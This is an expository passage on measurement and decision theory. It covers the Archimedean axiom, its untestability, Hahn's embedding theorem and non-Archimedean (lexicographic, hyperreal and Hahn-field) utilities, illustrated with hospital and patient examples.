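The last of these is the Archimedean axiom. The sixth ensures uniqueness, because without it a rod longer than every combination could have any sufficiently large number as its length. Not every pair of rods has to combine. Narens and Luce give a practical reason, that pan balances collapse under large weights, and a theoretical one, that some quantities, such as probability, have an upper limit.

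Any structure that satisfies these axioms has a measure with positive real values. The measure preserves the ranking, gives any combination of two objects the sum of their values, and is unique apart from the choice of unit.

The fourth axiom, which measurement theorists call solvability, does more work than it seems to. Suppose the hospital ranks only programmes that prevent at least one death. Enough copies of any such programme exceed any other, because the deaths prevented keep increasing, so the Archimedean axiom now holds. But n copies of (1, 1) make (n, n), which the hospital still ranks below n + 1 copies of (1, 0). An additive real utility would therefore have to satisfy

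n·u(1, 1) < (n + 1)·u(1, 0)

for every n, which is impossible if u(1, 1) is greater than u(1, 0). Solvability rules this case out, since no programme in the restricted set fits into the gap between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Algebraists call such a pair anomalous. OrderedSemigroups gives a proof that if a ranked set of quantities allows cancellation and has no anomalous pairs, it fits inside an Archimedean group and therefore inside the real numbers.

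### Standard sequences

A standard sequence consists of one copy of an object, two copies, three copies and so on. The marks on a tape measure are a standard sequence built from a one-millimetre length. If the rod g ends between the marks for 1,346 and 1,347 millimetres, its length is between 1.346 and 1.347 metres. Hölder's procedure narrows this range by using more copies of g, while a tape measure uses smaller steps. In terms of standard sequences, the Archimedean axiom requires every standard sequence that stays below some fixed object to be finite.

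For a long time, this method seemed to apply only to physics. Narens and Luce recount that in 1940 a majority of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. Psychologists had no operation like laying rods end to end. The same objection applies to preferences, because putting two job offers together does not make a better job offer.

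*Foundations of Measurement* answers the objection by building standard sequences out of intervals instead of objects. In a difference structure, a person compares the interval between two options with the interval between two others. Adjacent intervals join end to end as rods do, and a standard sequence is a series of options separated by intervals the person judges equal. Given suitable axioms, including an Archimedean one, there is a real-valued utility whose differences represent the sizes of the intervals. It is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

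### Conjoint structures

Conjoint structures need only a ranking of options that vary in two or more respects. Gérard Debreu published a theory of them in 1960, and Luce and John Tukey published a more general one in 1964. Narens and Luce give the example of an animal's preferences among amounts of food that arrive after various delays.

Suppose someone ranks job offers by salary and holiday. They are indifferent between £30,000 with 25 days of holiday and £34,000 with 20 days, so the rise from £30,000 to £34,000 is worth as much to them as the five extra days. They are also indifferent between £34,000 with 25 days and £39,000 with 20 days, so the rise from £34,000 to £39,000 is worth the same five days. The salaries £30,000, £34,000 and £39,000 therefore form a standard sequence with equal steps in value, and we can give them the utilities 0, 1 and 2. We can likewise use a fixed salary rise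 to mark out equal steps in holiday.

This makes sense only if the two considerations contribute separately. One requirement is independence, which here means that the ranking of salaries is the same at every amount of holiday, and vice versa. This differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. Another requirement is the Thomsen condition, which ensures that common terms cancel. Suppose the person is indifferent between £34,000 with 20 days and £30,000 with 25 days, and between £30,000 with 31 days and £39,000 with 20 days. Both comparisons include £30,000 and 20 days. Cancelling these leaves £34,000 with 31 days and £39,000 with 25 days, and the Thomsen condition requires the person to be indifferent between them.

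Eric Holman showed in 1971 how to turn such trade-offs into an operation that resembles adding lengths. Starting from £30,000 and 20 days of holiday, one adds two salaries by first finding the amount of holiday that makes £30,000 as good as the first salary with 20 days. The sum is the salary that, with 20 days, is as good as the second salary with that amount of holiday. For example, £34,000 added to itself gives £39,000, because the rises from £30,000 to £34,000 and from £34,000 to £39,000 are each worth five days. If preferences satisfy the Thomsen condition, grouping doesn't affect the result, just as it doesn't when one joins rods. If they also satisfy solvability and an Archimedean axiom, the theorem for lengths gives an additive real utility.

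In conjoint structures, solvability means that some amount of one good always offsets a given change in the other. A weaker version requires this only when the available amounts include one that is too small and one that is too large. Psychologists have carried out such constructions in experiments, and Narens and Luce cite work on loudness from 1972 and 1976.

If someone always takes the higher salary and uses holiday only to break ties, we cannot take even the first step in constructing a standard sequence of salaries. No amount of holiday makes £30,000 as good as £34,000 with 20 days, so both versions of solvability fail. The Archimedean axiom for conjoint structures restricts only standard sequences, so it does not rule out these preferences. A representation theorem can therefore exclude unlimited priority through solvability as well as through its Archimedean axiom.

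*Measurement representations of ordered, relational structures with archimedean ordered translations* (Luce, 1988) extends Hölder's method to structures in which objects do not combine. Luce applies the theorem to translations, which shift a whole structure onto itself while preserving all its relations and leaving no object in place. Multiplying every length by 1.1 is a translation, and performing one translation after another takes the place of addition. The structure has a real-valued ratio scale if, for any two objects, some translation carries one to the other, and if repeating any upward translation eventually overtakes every other translation. The third volume of *Foundations of Measurement* covers structures of this kind.

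The main theorems in *Foundations of Measurement* all give maps into the real numbers, or into lists of real numbers whose entries are added or otherwise combined into one number. Their axioms exclude preferences that give one consideration unlimited priority over another.

### Whether observations can test the axiom

To refute the Archimedean axiom, an observer would have to find quantities a and b such that b exceeds every finite multiple of a. But the observer can check only finitely many multiples, and even if 1,000a falls short of b, 1,001a might exceed it.

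The problem is just as serious for preferences. Suppose someone watches the hospital compare programmes that each improve at most 1,000 patients. The additive utility function 1,001m + n reproduces all these comparisons, even though the hospital gives preventing deaths unlimited priority. For any finite record of the hospital's choices, some finite weight on preventing deaths is large enough to fit the record. Testing other conditions, such as the Thomsen condition, doesn't help, because the hospital's ranking satisfies them.

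An observer can confirm the Archimedean axiom for a particular pair of quantities by producing enough copies of one to exceed the other, but cannot do this for every pair in an infinite set. Narens concludes that nobody can verify an Archimedean axiom empirically except in the most trivial cases, and attributes this to the axiom's form.

Most measurement axioms can be written in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects or some object and join finitely many statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It can express that three copies of a exceed b, since "three copies" is short for a sum with three terms. But the Archimedean axiom requires that one copy exceeds b, or two copies do, or three do, and so on. Expressing this requires an infinitely long statement or a way of referring to numbers of copies as well as to objects.

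Narens uses the compactness theorem, much as Rizza does to construct the hyperreal numbers, to prove that no set of first-order axioms true of ordinary lengths implies the Archimedean axiom. Given any such axioms, we can add the statements that a positive length a is less than another length b, that 2a is less than b, and so on for every whole number. Any finite selection of these statements holds if b is long enough, so some structure satisfies all of them along with the original axioms. In that structure a is infinitely small compared with b, which violates the Archimedean axiom. Narens generalises the argument to other kinds of measurement and shows that the Archimedean axiom is independent of the first-order axioms in all interesting cases.

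Narens also uses a theorem by Abraham Robinson and Elias Zakon that makes the gap look even wider. If every quantity in an ordered group can be divided into any number of equal parts, the group satisfies exactly the same first-order statements about order and addition as some Archimedean group. Pairs of real numbers, ordered lexicographically and added entry by entry, form such a group, so no first-order statement about ranking and adding them would show that the first entry has unlimited priority.

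But this is not a reason to suspect the Archimedean axiom in particular. In *Foundational aspects of theories of measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) point out that first-order axioms are inadequate for many theories of measurement in any case. If such axioms are true of one infinite structure, they are also true of structures of every larger size, including some with more levels than there are real numbers. So first-order axioms alone cannot guarantee real-valued measurement of infinitely many quantities.

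### Whether measurement needs the axiom

Someone who accepts that the axiom is untestable can still defend it as a harmless idealisation, like many others in measurement theory. Standard sequences, for example, assume perfect copies of an object, while real copies only seem equal because the comparison is not sensitive enough to tell them apart. In a separate paper, Krantz allows for this insensitivity and shows that finite sets of observations still yield approximate measures with known limits of error. Suppes (2006), in *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio-scale representations*, likewise treats ordinary measurement with a ruler or a set of weights as approximate. If every actual measurement is approximate, assuming that there are no infinitely small differences does not change any instrument's reading.

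The axiom also follows from the common assumption that a quantity has no gaps, meaning that every set of quantities with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Dfeuer gives a short proof in *Complete Totally Ordered Group is Archimedean*. Suppose all the multiples of a positive quantity x stay below y, and let m be their least upper bound. Since m − x is less than m, it is not an upper bound, so some multiple nx is larger than m − x. Then (n + 1)x is larger than m, which contradicts m being an upper bound. In the hospital's group, the programmes (0, n) have (1, 0) as an upper bound, but (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on are smaller upper bounds, and there is no least one.

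Luce and Narens, in *Philosophical and Foundational Issues in Measurement Theory*, describe the Archimedean axiom and Cantor's nineteenth-century account of the continuum as two ways of excluding infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Ancient mathematicians used the axiom, and Cantor's account is often used for the same purpose. The axiom can be proved from the existence of least upper bounds, so anyone who already treats length as a continuum makes no further assumption by adding it. The proof provides no independent evidence for the axiom, because the absence of gaps is a stronger assumption and no easier to observe.

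Brent Mundy (1987), in *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, argues that there is no physical basis for assuming an Archimedean axiom. Mundy takes a realist view of theoretical quantities, so the objection is not simply that the axiom goes beyond what we can observe. Mundy argues that physical scales should meet conditions close to those of "weak" extensive measurement, where a scale never reverses the order of two objects but may give the same number to two objects that differ. From these conditions, Mundy derives the existence and uniqueness of physical scales without an Archimedean axiom. In *Extensive measurement and ratio functions*, Mundy (1988) also constructs numerical scales from ratios between pairs of objects in structures that need not be Archimedean.

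Weak scales suit physics better than preferences. A physicist loses little by ignoring differences too small for any instrument to register. Measuring the hospital's programmes in units of (1, 0) produced a weak scale, which gives every programme (m, n) the value m. If the hospital relied on this scale, it would have no reason to choose one programme over another that prevents the same number of deaths, and such choices may be most of those it faces.

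The axiom is also harder to defend as an idealisation when the objects are preferences. The function 1,001m + n is harmless while every programme improves at most 1,000 patients. If the hospital later considers one that improves 1,002, the function ranks it above preventing a death, which the hospital would never do. Choices among the smaller programmes would not have revealed this problem, but the hospital can also write down a rule that no number of improvements justifies a preventable death. Such a rule covers every number of copies. It may not describe what the hospital would do in practice, but it gives us a reason to doubt the axiom that we could not get from any set of rods. Narens proves that we can drop the axiom and keep the rest of the theory of extensive measurement if we let the values lie in a larger number system than the reals.

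## Measurement without the Archimedean axiom

The hospital ranks programmes first by m, the number of deaths prevented, and then by n, the number of patients improved. No additive real-valued utility represents this ranking, but m + εn does if ε is an infinitesimal. The values of two programmes then add up to the value of both together, and one prevented death is worth more than any number of improved patients. In 1907 the Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn proved that every ordered group in which a + b = b + a has a similar representation, using lists of real numbers with one entry for each level of priority. There may be infinitely many levels.

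### Archimedean classes

Two non-zero quantities belong to the same Archimedean class if, ignoring minus signs, enough copies of either one add up to more than the other, so neither is infinitely large or infinitely small relative to the other. The hospital's programmes fall into two such classes.

- Programmes (m, n) where m is not zero. For example, (1, 0) and (3, −40) are in the same class, because four copies of (1, 0) exceed (3, −40), and a single copy of (3, −40) exceeds (1, 0).
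- Programmes (0, n) where n is not zero. Six copies of (0, 1) exceed (0, 5), but no number of copies exceeds (1, 0).

The number of classes is the number of levels of unlimited priority, which can be smaller than the number of considerations. If the hospital ranked programmes by 50m + n, every programme with a non-zero value would be in the same class. If it kept its original ranking and broke remaining ties by shorter waiting time, there would be a third class. Kuhlmann and Nart (2021) note in *Cuts and small extensions of abelian ordered groups* that lists of k real numbers in lexicographic order have k classes. The class of a list depends only on the position of its first non-zero entry.

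There can also be infinitely many classes. Suppose a government judges policies by their long-run benefits. The total benefit of each policy after x years is a polynomial in x, such as 3x² + x, and one policy is better than another if its total is higher from some year onwards. A policy with a total of 0.001x² overtakes one with a total of 1,000x after a million years. Other positive coefficients would only change the date, so x² is infinitely large relative to x, and x is infinitely large relative to any constant. Each power of x has its own class, so there is no highest class. *The Amalgamation Property for automorphisms of ordered abelian groups* (2022) uses a similar example that also allows negative powers, so there is no lowest class either.

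In the hyperreal numbers, by contrast, Narens proves that there is another class between any two. For instance, the class of √ε lies between those of 1 and an infinitesimal ε. If n copies of √ε added up to at least 1, then ε would be at least 1/n², which is impossible for an infinitesimal. If n copies of ε added up to at least √ε, then √ε would be at least 1/n, which is impossible because √ε is also infinitesimal.

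We can measure the quantities in a single class with real numbers if we ignore everything infinitely smaller. To do this, we take the quantities in that class and all lower classes, and treat two of them as equal if their difference lies in one of the lower classes. The resulting group is Archimedean, so by Hölder's theorem it has an additive real measure. In the hospital's higher class, (3, −40) and (3, 5) count as equal, and the measure is m. The lower class has nothing below it to ignore, and its measure is n.

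### Hahn's embedding theorem

Hahn's theorem combines these separate measures into lists of real numbers, with one position for each class and higher classes first. It states that every ordered group with commutative addition is isomorphic to a group of such lists, added entry by entry and ordered lexicographically. In Hölder's theorem, commutativity follows from the Archimedean axiom, but without that axiom we have to assume it.

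When there are infinitely many classes, the theorem requires the positions of the non-zero entries in each list to be well-ordered, which means that every non-empty set of these positions has a first member. In the example of the government's policies, there is no highest possible power of x, so the list of coefficients has no beginning. A list with 1 in every position would have no first non-zero entry, and the lexicographic rule could not determine whether it was positive or negative. This problem does not arise for polynomials, because every non-zero polynomial has a highest power.

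For the hospital, the theorem gives back the pairs (m, n). It is more informative for the government, whose rule compares totals in the distant future and is stated without any priorities. That rule is nevertheless equivalent to comparing the coefficients of the highest power first, then those of the next highest, and so on.

The theorem also shows how much addition simplifies the problem. When only the ranking matters, a real-valued utility may not exist even if no consideration has unlimited priority, as with the order ω₁. An ordered group with commutative addition has an additive real measure unless it has more than one Archimedean class. Adding two of Hahn's lists entry by entry also gives the list for the sum of the quantities, whereas adding two of Chipman's sequences this way does not represent combining the options.

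Hausner and Wendel (1952), in *Ordered vector spaces*, proved a version of the theorem for ordered real vector spaces, where one can multiply quantities by any real number as well as add and subtract them. Their map preserves this multiplication. The measure for each class takes every real value, whereas the hospital's two measures take only whole numbers. Any two quantities in the same class have a definite ratio, because exactly one real multiple of the second equals the first or differs from it by something infinitely smaller. This version suits lotteries better than Hahn's original because probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1.

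### The proof and the axiom of choice

The hard part of the proof is finding an entry for every class at once. Hölder's theorem directly gives a quantity's first non-zero entry, but to find the later entries we must separate the quantity into parts of different sizes. Kuhlmann and Nart outline a proof roughly as follows.

1. Enlarge the group so that one can divide every quantity by any whole number. For the hospital, this adds programmes such as (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/3).
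2. For each class, let H be the set of quantities in that class or a lower one, together with zero. Choose a complement of H, which is a set of quantities, closed under addition and under multiplication by fractions, such that every quantity is the sum of exactly one member of H and one member of the complement.
3. To find the entry of a quantity for this class, take the part that lies in H, ignore any difference that belongs to a lower class, and apply Hölder's theorem to what is left.
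4. Check that the lists preserve the ranking. A quantity has entry zero for every class above its own, and its entry for its own class is positive if the quantity is positive.

The complement is not unique. For the hospital's lower class, H consists of the programmes (0, n), and its complement could be, for example, the fractional multiples of (1, 0) or those of (1, 7). With (1, 0), the programme (1, 3) splits into (1, 0) and (0, 3), so its second entry is 3. With (1, 7), it splits into (1, 7) and (0, −4), so its second entry is −4. In general, the second choice turns (m, n) into (m, n − 7m). The ranking stays the same because the second entry matters only between programmes with the same m, and subtracting 7m changes both second entries by the same amount.

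If there are infinitely many classes, we need infinitely many complements, and they have to fit together, so that a larger H always has a smaller complement. A lemma by Bernhard Banaschewski shows that such complements exist. Its proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Hausner and Wendel instead start with a map on part of the vector space, show how to extend it to include one more vector, and use Zorn's lemma to extend it to the whole space. Clifford adapted their method to ordered groups in *Note on Hahn’s theorem on ordered abelian groups* (1954).

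*The Hahn representation theorem for ℓ-groups in ZFA* (2000) offers alternative proofs that avoid the full axiom of choice for the totally ordered groups considered here, although they may still use a weaker form. The proof for a real vector space with finitely many classes needs no such axiom, because we can pick one quantity from each class and write every other quantity as a combination of them.

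The proof is not in doubt. Wang (2025), in *Hahn embedding theorem*, announced a nearly complete version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The only missing step was in the use of Zorn's lemma. The Lean community's *Hahn embedding theorem* now has the full proof.

### Hyperreal measures

In 1974, Narens proved representation theorems that assign positive hyperreal numbers to objects such as rods, which do not form a group. One theorem covers structures in which any two objects can be combined. It assumes the axioms for extensive structures except the Archimedean axiom and solvability. Every such structure has an additive hyperreal measure that preserves the ranking.

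The theorem therefore covers the hospital's programmes that prevent at least one death, which satisfy the Archimedean axiom but have no additive real utility. In the hyperreals, (1, 0) can have the value 1 and (1, 1) the value 1 + ε. For every whole number n, n + nε is less than n + 1, so n copies of (1, 1) are worth less than n + 1 copies of (1, 0), as the ranking requires.

The proof first forms an ordered group from differences between objects, then adds fractions of every quantity. Robinson and Zakon's theorem supplies an Archimedean group with the same first-order properties. Hölder's theorem maps this group into the reals, and the compactness theorem then uses that map to give one from the original group to a hyperreal system. The argument shows that a measure exists but gives no formula for it.

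When some objects cannot combine, Narens distinguishes small objects from large ones. An object is small if some other object exceeds any number of copies of it. Suppose the hospital's budget covers at most 20 prevented deaths, and programmes that prevent deaths may leave some patients worse off, so n can be negative for those programmes. Programmes that prevent no deaths are small, and the rest are large. Small objects always combine with one another, but large ones may not, and the theorem requires large objects to meet two further conditions. First, if the gap between two large objects is bigger than every small object, some large object must fit into it. For example, (1, −5) exactly fills the gap between (2, 5) and (3, 0). Second, for every large object there must be two large objects that together exceed it. The hospital's programmes meet both conditions, so they have an additive hyperreal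 measure despite the budget limit.

The real numbers can measure every Archimedean structure. Narens states, without giving the proofs, that for any given set of structures, including non-Archimedean ones, a single hyperreal system can measure them all. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If we accept it, a hyperreal system with no more members than the real line can measure every structure of that size or smaller.

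Heinz Skala began applying the same ideas to utility in about 1970. Skala's monograph *Non-Archimedean Utility Theory* (1975) includes the theorem, cited by Rizza, that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function with values in some hyperreal system. It also covers additive utilities, conjoint measurement, a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and games. The theorem about rankings is the least informative part, since it holds for every such ranking, while theorems about options that can be combined are more informative because their axioms restrict how values add up.

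### Hahn fields

We can add and subtract Hahn's lists, but they have no natural multiplication. We can define one by writing the entries as coefficients of powers of an infinitesimal ε. The list (2, 3) becomes 2 + 3ε, and we multiply such expressions as in school algebra.

A Hahn field consists of all series of this kind with real coefficients, where the exponents come from a chosen ordered group and the exponents with non-zero coefficients are well-ordered. A series is positive if its leading coefficient, the one with the lowest exponent, is positive. For example, let

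s = 2 + 3ε and t = 1 − ε + 4ε².

Adding matching coefficients gives

s + t = 3 + 2ε + 4ε².

To multiply, we multiply every term of s by every term of t and add the exponents. This gives 2 − 2ε + 8ε² from the first term of s and 3ε − 3ε² + 12ε³ from the second, so

st = 2 + ε + 5ε² + 12ε³.

Here s is greater than t because s − t = 1 + 4ε − 4ε², which has a positive leading coefficient.

Division usually produces an infinite series. The reciprocal of s begins 1/2 − (3/4)ε + (9/8)ε², and multiplying these terms by s gives 1 + (27/8)ε³. Each further term removes the error at one power of ε and leaves a smaller one. The series are formal, so they need not converge as sums of real numbers. For example, the series 1 + ε + 2ε² + 6ε³ + …, whose coefficients are the factorials, belongs to a Hahn field, though it diverges when ε is replaced by any real number other than zero.

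The well-ordering of the exponents also makes multiplication possible. To find the coefficient of ε² in a product, we add the contributions of all pairs of exponents, one from each series, that sum to 2. If there were infinitely many such pairs, the exponents from one series would include an endlessly increasing sequence, and the matching exponents from the other would decrease endlessly. But a well-ordered set contains no endlessly decreasing sequence, so each coefficient is a finite sum.

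In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that every totally ordered real vector space embeds in a Hahn field. The embedding preserves the ranking, addition and multiplication by real numbers. They need the result for a theory of coherent preferences among gambles. To construct the embedding, they choose one positive quantity from each Archimedean class and make one of these the unit, with value 1. They assign each of the others its own power of ε, with a positive exponent if its class is lower than the unit's and a negative exponent if it is higher.

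In the hospital example, we allow m and n to be any real numbers, so that programmes form a vector space. If the unit is (1, 0), the programme (m, n) has the value m + nε. If the unit is instead (0, 1), an improved patient has the value 1, a prevented death has the infinite value ε⁻¹, and (m, n) has the value mε⁻¹ + n.

If a vector space has only one Archimedean class, zero is the only exponent we need, so the field is the real numbers and the theorem reduces to Hölder's. If the space has more than one class, the field must contain infinitesimals.

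Pedersen and Alexander also describe their field as the smallest Archimedean complete extension of the reals that contains the vector space. An ordered field is Archimedean complete if it cannot be extended without adding a new Archimedean class. Without this condition, their field would not be the smallest, because the quotients of polynomials in ε form a smaller field that contains every value m + nε. With the condition, the claim is right when the vector space has one or two Archimedean classes but too strong when it has three. Suppose the hospital uses reductions in waiting time, w, as a third consideration. Pedersen and Alexander's construction takes its exponents from the vector space, so the exponents for n and w differ by an amount infinitely smaller than either, and the exponents fall into more than one Archimedean class. But the values m + nε + wε² need only whole-number exponents,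 and the Hahn field with those exponents is smaller and still Archimedean complete.

### Laurent series, the Levi-Civita field and the larger Hahn field

The Hahn field with integer exponents is the field of Laurent series. Each series has a lowest exponent, which may be negative. This field is enough for any finite list of priorities, but ε has no square root in it.

If the exponents can be fractions, ε has the square root ε^(1/2). Pedersen and Alexander call the Hahn field with fractional exponents the Levi-Civita field, and they describe its members as series whose exponents rise without bound. That description fits the usual Levi-Civita field, where each series has only finitely many terms below any given exponent. But their own definition of a Hahn field allows more. It requires only that the exponents be well-ordered, and so it admits the series

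1 + ε^(1/2) + ε^(2/3) + ε^(3/4) + …

The exponents keep rising but never reach 1, and the series could continue with a term in ε after all of them. The series belongs to the Hahn field but not to the Levi-Civita field, so the Levi-Civita field is a proper subfield of the Hahn field.

The difference matters for calculation because a series in the Levi-Civita field has only finitely many terms up to any chosen exponent, so we can write them all out. A series in the Hahn field may have infinitely many terms before it reaches ε. We need neither field for the hospital or the three-level ranking, because Laurent series can represent both examples.

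### What remains of uniqueness

An additive real measure is unique once we choose a unit, but an additive measure with infinitesimal values involves more choices. The table gives four additive utilities that all represent the hospital's ranking.

| Utility | Value of (1, 0) | Value of (0, 5) | Value of (0, 10) | (1, 0) divided by (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + εn | 1 | 5ε | 10ε | 1/(5ε) |
| m + 2εn | 1 | 10ε | 20ε | 1/(10ε) |
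| m + ε²n | 1 | 5ε² | 10ε² | 1/(5ε²) |
| m + ε(n + 7m) | 1 + 7ε | 5ε | 10ε | 1/(5ε) + 7/5 |

All four make improving ten patients exactly twice as valuable as improving five, so this ratio is a fact about the hospital's preferences. All four also make preventing a death infinitely many times more valuable than improving five patients, but the particular infinite number differs between them.

Any additive utility for the hospital whose values have the form x + εy is

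αm + ε(βn + γm),

where α and β are positive real numbers and γ is any real number. The constants α and β are the units for the two classes. The constant γ comes from the choice of complement in the proof of Hahn's theorem. The hospital's records suggest setting it to zero, because they list deaths and improvements separately, and it is natural to give a programme that only prevents deaths no value for improvements. If we knew only how the programmes rank and combine, nothing would favour zero over 7.

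The same pattern holds in general. *Tropical adic spaces I* (2022) uses the fact that the map from a single Archimedean class into the reals is unique up to a constant factor. *Small extensions of abelian ordered groups* (2020) fixes the constants by assigning the value 1 to a chosen member of each class, and calls the whole embedding non-canonical.

Ratios between quantities in the same class therefore stay meaningful if we ignore infinitely smaller differences. Under the utility m + εn, the programme (2, 5) has 2 + 5ε times the utility of (1, 0), and under m + 2εn it has 2 + 10ε times the utility. Both ratios are infinitely close to 2, as is the ratio under any other utility of this form.

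Narens isolates the meaningful part by giving every object a real number. Within a class, these numbers add up as usual. When objects from different classes combine, the result gets the number of the object from the higher class. For the hospital's programmes, the number is m if the programme prevents any deaths and n otherwise. Narens obtains these numbers from hyperreal values with a version of Hölder's counting procedure. He chooses an infinitesimal smaller than the value of every object, counts how many copies of it fit into each object's value, and divides that count by the count for a unit in the same class. Both counts are infinite, but their ratio is finite. With unit (1, 0) and the utility m + εn, the ratio for (3, 4) is infinitely close to 3 + 4ε, and rounding it to the nearest real number gives 3.

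These numbers are unique except for the choice of unit in each class, and changing the unit in one class does not affect the numbers in the others. But they are not a utility function, because (1, 0), (1, 5) and (0, 1) all get 1. To recover the hospital's ranking, we also need each programme's class and the infinitely small differences between programmes with the same number.

### Whether infinitesimal values are arbitrary

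A possible objection to infinitesimal utilities is that they add distinctions that are not in the preferences. Nothing the hospital does could show that an improved patient is worth ε rather than 2ε or ε². The problem seems worse if the values are hyperreals, because the usual constructions prove that a suitable system exists without specifying one.

The part of this objection about units also applies to ordinary measurement. A length of 2.54 centimetres is also a length of 1 inch, so the number means nothing without a unit, but that doesn't make length arbitrary. Similarly, the value 5ε means nothing until we choose a unit for improved patients. The hospital's preferences still determine that (0, 5) is worth five times (0, 1), and that both are infinitely less valuable than (1, 0).

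The objection that nobody can specify the number system applies to some hyperreal representations, but not to Hahn fields. Once we choose the exponents, the definition settles which series belong to the field, how to add and multiply them, and which of two is larger. Defining the field does not require the axiom of choice. In 2014 Pedersen stated, without a full proof, that coherent preferences have utilities in an extension of the reals, which could be either a hyperreal system built by a routine ultraproduct or a Hahn field. The proof that Pedersen and Alexander published in 2025 uses the Hahn field, which makes the range of values explicit. When there are infinitely many classes, the map from options to values can still depend on the axiom of choice, so we may be unable to say which value a given option receives.

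One can also choose a field first and look for axioms that make the values unique within it. Hammond (1997) does this for probabilities in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, using a minimal field with infinitesimals. His axioms are similar to standard ones for subjective probability, and preferences that satisfy them determine a unique probability for each event, which may be infinitesimal. This is stronger than showing only that such probabilities exist, but the uniqueness is relative to an infinitesimal fixed in advance. In the field of quotients of polynomials in ε, for example, replacing ε by 2ε preserves the arithmetic and the order, so the field alone cannot determine whether an event's probability should be ε or 2ε.

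The objection is strongest against structure that corresponds to nothing in the preferences. A hyperreal utility for the hospital allows values around √ε, which are infinitely greater than the value of an improved patient and infinitely smaller than that of a prevented death, although the hospital recognises no such level of priority. Hahn's lists avoid this because they have one entry for each class that occurs in the preferences. Products raise a similar problem. If waiting time is a third consideration, the utility m + εn + ε²w might suggest that the ratio of the value of a prevented death to that of an improved patient equals the ratio of the value of an improved patient to that of a unit of w. But m + εn + ε³w represents the same ranking and the same sums, and under that utility the two ratios differ. The product of two infinitesimals has meaning for the preferences only if the preferences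 involve products, as they do when an agent weights the value of an outcome by its probability.

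## Expected utility without the continuity axiom

The patient who minimises the chance of death before considering anything else satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that any complete and transitive preference order over lotteries that satisfies independence has a linear utility whose values are lists of real numbers in lexicographic order. Conversely, any such utility produces preferences that satisfy these three axioms. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, the lists need only one component.

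For the patient's three outcomes, the utilities can be

u(D) = (0, 0), u(B) = (1, 0), u(A) = (1, 1).

A lottery with probabilities a, b and d then has the utility a(1, 1) + b(1, 0) + d(0, 0) = (a + b, a). The first component is the chance of survival, and the second is the chance of a good result. Suppose one treatment gives A, B and D the probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Their utilities are (0.98, 0.50) and (0.97, 0.90). The patient chooses the first treatment because 0.98 is greater than 0.97, and the much better chance of a good result under the second treatment makes no difference.

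Each component is an ordinary expected utility. The first is the average of a function that assigns 0 to death and 1 to the other two outcomes, and the second is the average of a function that assigns 1 to the good result and 0 to the others.

### The proof

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove the theorem for any set of options that contains all mixtures of its members. They turn the ranking of lotteries into an ordering of a vector space, then apply the version of Hahn's theorem that Hausner and Wendel proved for ordered vector spaces.

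1. Subtract one lottery from another, outcome by outcome, to get a vector of changes in probability. The first treatment minus the second is (−0.40, 0.41, −0.01). These differences and their positive multiples form a vector space.
2. Call a vector positive if it is a positive multiple of p − q for some lotteries p and q where p is better than q. The same vector can come from many pairs of lotteries, so we have to check that all the pairs agree. Suppose p − q = λ(s − t), where λ is positive and s is better than t. Then p + λt = q + λs, so mixing p with t gives the same lottery as mixing q with s in the same proportion. By independence, mixing p with s is better than mixing p with t, and is therefore better than mixing q with s. By independence again, p is better than q.
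3. Check that the sum of two positive vectors is positive. If p is better than q and s is better than t, a mixture of p and s is better than the same mixture of q and s, which is better than the same mixture of q and t.
4. Treat the difference between two equally good lotteries as zero. Because the preferences are complete, every other vector is either positive or negative, so the space is totally ordered. The embedding theorem then gives each vector a list of real numbers, with one entry for each Archimedean class.
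5. Choose a reference lottery r and let u(p) be the list for p − r. This utility is linear because the difference between a mixture and r is the same mixture of the differences.

For the patient, we can take a sure D as the reference. The improvement from D to B is the vector (0, 1, −1), and the improvement from B to A is (1, −1, 0). Every other difference is a combination of these two. The first improvement is infinitely greater than the second, because no chance of a good result makes up for any added risk of death. The embedding can therefore assign the two improvements the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), so B has utility (1, 0) and A has utility (1, 1).

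For finitely many outcomes, Blume and colleagues sketch a more geometric proof that does not need the embedding theorem. The positive vectors form a convex set that excludes zero. Some plane through zero, or its equivalent in other dimensions, therefore has no positive vectors on one side and at least some on the other. The first utility function gives which side of the plane a vector is on and how far away it is. It is zero for improvements that lie in the plane itself, so we repeat the procedure inside the plane to get a second function, and so on. For the patient, the first plane contains all changes that leave the chance of death the same, and improvements within it raise the chance of a good result. The procedure ends because each plane has fewer dimensions than the last.

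### The number of components

With n outcomes, the utility needs at most n − 1 components. Probabilities sum to 1, so the differences between lotteries span n − 1 dimensions. Vectors from different Archimedean classes are linearly independent, because infinitely smaller vectors cannot cancel the largest one. The patient has three outcomes and two levels of priority, which is the maximum. An agent with two outcomes can have only one level, so it cannot violate continuity.

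A utility may need only two components even when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) describes an investor who prefers the gamble with the higher expected return and, between gambles with equal expected returns, the one with the smaller variance. Variance is not linear in probabilities, but for a return x it equals the expected value of x² minus the square of the expected value of x. Two gambles with the same expected return therefore differ in variance only if they differ in the expected value of x². This means a linear utility that assigns (x, −x²) to each return x represents the investor's preferences. For example, a sure £10 has the utility (10, −100), and an even chance of £0 or £20 has the utility (10, −200), so the investor prefers the sure £10.

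Other preferences need infinitely many components. For example, an agent might face an endless series of prizes, each infinitely better than the one before. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the highest prize to which they give different probabilities and prefers the lottery more likely to give it. If every lottery involves only finitely many prizes, such a prize always exists when the lotteries differ. The utility has a component for each prize, but no component comes first, because there is always a higher prize. McCarthy and colleagues prove that for every totally ordered set, some preference satisfying Hausner's axioms has a hierarchy of components with exactly that order.

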